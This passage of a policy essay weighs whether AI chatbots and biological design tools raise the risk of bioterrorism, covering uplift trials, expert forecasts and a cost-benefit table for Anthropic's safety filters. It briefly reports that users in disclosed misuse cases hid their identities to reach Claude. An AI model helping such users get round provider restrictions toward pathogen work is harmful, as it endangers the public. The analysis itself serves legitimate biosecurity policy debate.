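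In *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, the blogger oliviahelens goes further, calling a bioterrorist attack closer to an inevitability than a low-probability event and finding it surprising that none has happened yet. That surprise is a reason to consider whether the estimate was too high. The post is more convincing on base rates, where it argues that people wrongly assume the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. Few people in the early 1930s would have predicted a bomb that could destroy a city.

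Mauroni's challenge to name one existing terrorist group with such ambitions is also hard to answer. Amodei cites the Unabomber, Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo, which shows that such people have existed but not who they might be today.

The main difference from the years after 2001 is that researchers have tested part of the claim, and the results contradicted both camps. Far fewer novices with AI completed the Active Site laboratory trial than specialists and forecasters had predicted, but models matched expert virologists at troubleshooting years before most specialists expected. The post-2001 precedent would lead one to expect experts to overrate what beginners achieve with AI, but they have also underrated the models.

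Scientists were divided in the same way over the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Wain-Hobson writes in *Anthropic Park 2* that, in the reactions *Science* collected, people with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger, while academics tended to play it down. The virologist Kristian Andersen called the work just basic research and, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek summary of the coverage, pointed out that researchers often study mutations that already occur in nature. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, had seen no case that people could not have managed without AI, though he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Koblentz said that nobody could determine from the report how the research related to any state weapons programme. According to enikos.gr's retelling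 of a *New York Times* analysis, Drew Endy called the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited but expected models built for biology to change that.

Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against risky virology, answers that the users in all five cases hid who they were, and that conscientious researchers do not do this. The concealment is suspicious but not conclusive, because Anthropic bars users in some countries, and an ordinary scientist there would also have to hide to use Claude.

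### Whether the old base rate still holds

The main reply to the argument from precedent is that attacks were rare because of barriers that AI is lowering, so the past rate is a poor guide to the future. Amodei argues that few people have both the motive and the ability to carry out such an attack. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The disturbed loner who wants to kill many people lacks the skill and discipline. If AI gives the loner a virologist's skill, this protection disappears.

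Brent, McKelvey and Matheny, who all worked at RAND, made a related case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, arguing that advances in biology and AI were putting dangerous pathogens within reach of more states and small groups. Jasper Götting of SecureBio stresses that asking a chatbot one question is much easier than hunting for the pieces of an answer. He told *Transformer* that people had paid less attention to the operational side of an attack, where chatbots might also help attackers.

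Transformer also supplies the best evidence for the other side. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, so far more people have the relevant training than in 2001, yet attacks have not become more common. That suggests that few people have the motive. Amodei could answer that he expects people with doctorates to lack the motive, so their good behaviour is not evidence of what others would do with the same skill. I think that answer succeeds, but it also means that the historical record cannot confirm his theory. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether knowledge was the barrier.

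Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that the people who might gain most from AI may not want a bioweapon. It could infect them, it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it takes months of patience. Mauroni asks why an angry loner would not buy a rifle instead. Amodei considers this lack of motive flimsy protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown great patience. But the hijackers' method needed no laboratory, so their example does not show that terrorists would be as patient in developing a bioweapon.

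A rifle is a good substitute for a bioweapon if the attacker wants to kill dozens of people, but not if he wants a pandemic. The disagreement is therefore about how many people want a pandemic and would keep working towards one through months of failure. In Righetti's model, most of the attempts with AI help come from science and engineering graduates, and only about a fifth come from people like Amodei's untrained loner.

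How far AI has lowered the barrier is also uncertain. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". That estimate fits the results of Anthropic's trial of written plans. The results of the Active Site trial, where people had to do the laboratory work, are compatible with a doubling but do not favour it.

A bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks takes a middle position, concluding that AI helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot yet invent new ones. Specialised design tools, which are separate from chatbots, have raised the share of designed proteins that bind their targets from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, so small teams can do what once took far more work. But when a Stanford team used such a tool to design whole viruses that infect bacteria,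 only about 5% of the designs worked, and all of those were at least 92% identical to a known virus. The researcher also concludes that every route still requires a trained technician, though tens of thousands of people have that training.

The same article accuses the biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, of complacency. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes Wilke at length. Wilke accepts that an AI-designed agent might kill hundreds or a couple of thousand people, but is confident that an attack killing millions is not a worry for another few decades. He argues that viruses face a trade-off between killing their hosts and spreading, which AI cannot simply reason its way around, and that COVID-19 was close to the worst possible case. That ceiling is not very reassuring, because COVID-19 killed many millions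 and the epidemics in Righetti's model kill at most 10 million. Wilke and Righetti disagree instead about whether anyone could make such a virus.

### How large a discount the record supports

The size of the discount depends on how high the forecast was. Suppose an analyst initially gave equal weight to a published forecast of nuclear terrorism and to a 1% chance per decade. After two decades without an attack, the analyst should cut the average estimate by about a third if the forecast was 29% per decade, by more than half if it was 50% per decade, and by about 95% if it was Garwin's 20% a year.

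Righetti's estimate without AI, 0.15% a year, implies a 96% chance of no such epidemic in 25 years. The quiet record gives almost no reason to lower it, and it cannot test the increase he attributes to AI. More recent comparisons are a better guide to that:

- The forecasters in the Active Site trial overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold.
- The specialists and superforecasters who entered their own numbers in Righetti's model arrived at about 6,000 extra deaths a year, half his figure.
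- In the 2022 forecasting tournament, biorisk experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity almost four times as high as superforecasters did.

A tenfold cut would be larger than any of these. But the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave estimates of human extinction that differed by a factor of a hundred, so claims about extinction deserve a much larger discount than claims about epidemics.

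### A sensitivity check

Righetti's central estimate was that AI help could cause 12,000 extra deaths a year, a loss equivalent to about $100 billion. The table reduces that estimate to a tenth and then a hundredth, and shows what share of the extra deaths a measure would have to prevent to cover its cost. Filters at 1% of Anthropic's computing bill would cost at most $180 million a year. Amodei says filters have come close to 5% of the cost of running some models, which would be at most about $900 million a year. The last column covers a delay that costs Anthropic a tenth of a year's sales, about $6.7 billion at its third-quarter rate.

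| Extra deaths a year | Loss a year | Filters at 1% | Filters at 5% | Year-long delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,000 | $100 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 7% |
| 1,200 | $10 billion | 2% | 9% | 67% |
| 120 | $1 billion | 18% | 90% | more than all of them |

The cheap filters still look worthwhile after a tenfold cut, because they would need to prevent only one in 50 of the deaths that AI help causes anywhere. After a hundredfold cut they are doubtful, because Anthropic's filters alone would have to prevent nearly a fifth of those deaths, and an attacker could use a rival's model or download one. Amodei fears that companies will drop their filters to save money, which would reduce the protection further.

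The table also leaves out the harm filters do to research. If blocked questions slowed progress enough to raise American cancer deaths by 0.02%, the filters would cause 120 deaths a year, as many as they could prevent in the bottom row. A sceptic who accepts the hundredfold cut should therefore support filters only if they are very precise.

The same check limits what a government or company should do. After a tenfold cut, a measure against this danger is worth at most $10 billion a year if it removes all the added risk, and $2.5 billion if it removes a quarter. To be worthwhile, the year-long delay would have to prevent two-thirds of the extra deaths, which one company's delay could hardly do. Amodei has acknowledged that regulation can directly reduce a technology's benefits. On biology, he wants transparency rules first and targeted laws once the risk is clearer, though he thinks the time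 for such laws may be near.

These limits disappear if the attack could kill everyone. A 1 in 30 chance per century of killing 8 billion people is an expected 2.7 million deaths a year, and discounting that a hundredfold still leaves 27,000, more than twice Righetti's undiscounted figure. Discounting cannot restrain spending when the starting number is that large, so Thorstad's demand for an argument supporting the number matters more than the choice of discount. The measures also have to compete with others for funding. Mauroni asks how much the government should spend on this remote chance when a natural pandemic is much more probable, and two of the specialists Transformer interviewed, Batalis and David Manheim, thought most of the useful work on biological risk had little to do with AI. Vaccines, clean indoor air and DNA screening would help whether or not the fears about chatbots are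 right.

### Observations that would separate the two views

More years without an attempt will not settle the dispute soon. Righetti's figures imply about one attempt every 14 years with AI help and one every 115 years without it. The chance of a decade with no attempt is about 50% at the first rate and 92% at the second, so such a decade would change a fair-minded observer's view only slightly.

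Laboratory trials could provide much better evidence. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, lists among the open questions how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. A trial with 2026 models that included people with some training would address this question directly. If about 6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 110 to detect a tripling. Active Site's groups had 77 and 76 people. A large trial that found no gain would greatly weaken the claim that AI is removing the barrier, at least for the models it tested, while a threefold gain would weaken the claim that the old rate still applies.

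Unlike trials, DNA orders could provide evidence about motive. Once the American screening rules take full effect in October 2027, suppliers will have to report suspicious orders. If untrained people with no plausible reason start trying to buy dangerous sequences, Amodei's worry about motive will look much better founded. If almost all the reports involve careless scientists, Olvera and Mauroni's position will look stronger, though a careful attacker might avoid the screened suppliers.

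Another sign is which weapons people choose when they use AI to plan attacks. Amodei notes that attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biology. If they keep choosing guns and bombs as the models improve, that supports Olvera's view that AI doesn't change the choice of weapon. A rise in chemical attacks by people with no training in chemistry would be an early sign that AI is giving people with the motive for such attacks the ability to carry them out. That rise would probably come before any biological attack because chemical weapons are easier to make.

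Wilke's estimate of a few decades would be too long if researchers used the design tools to produce working viruses far less than 92% similar to known ones, or if AI predicted how a change would affect both severity and spread without years of experiments. Lentzos and colleagues want governments, outside experts or an advisory body under the treaty banning biological weapons to carry out structured assessments of such developments. They stress that the rarity of attacks is no reason to ignore AI. An assessment of AI would need to estimate the size of the total risk, which the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment did not give when it ranked disease agents.
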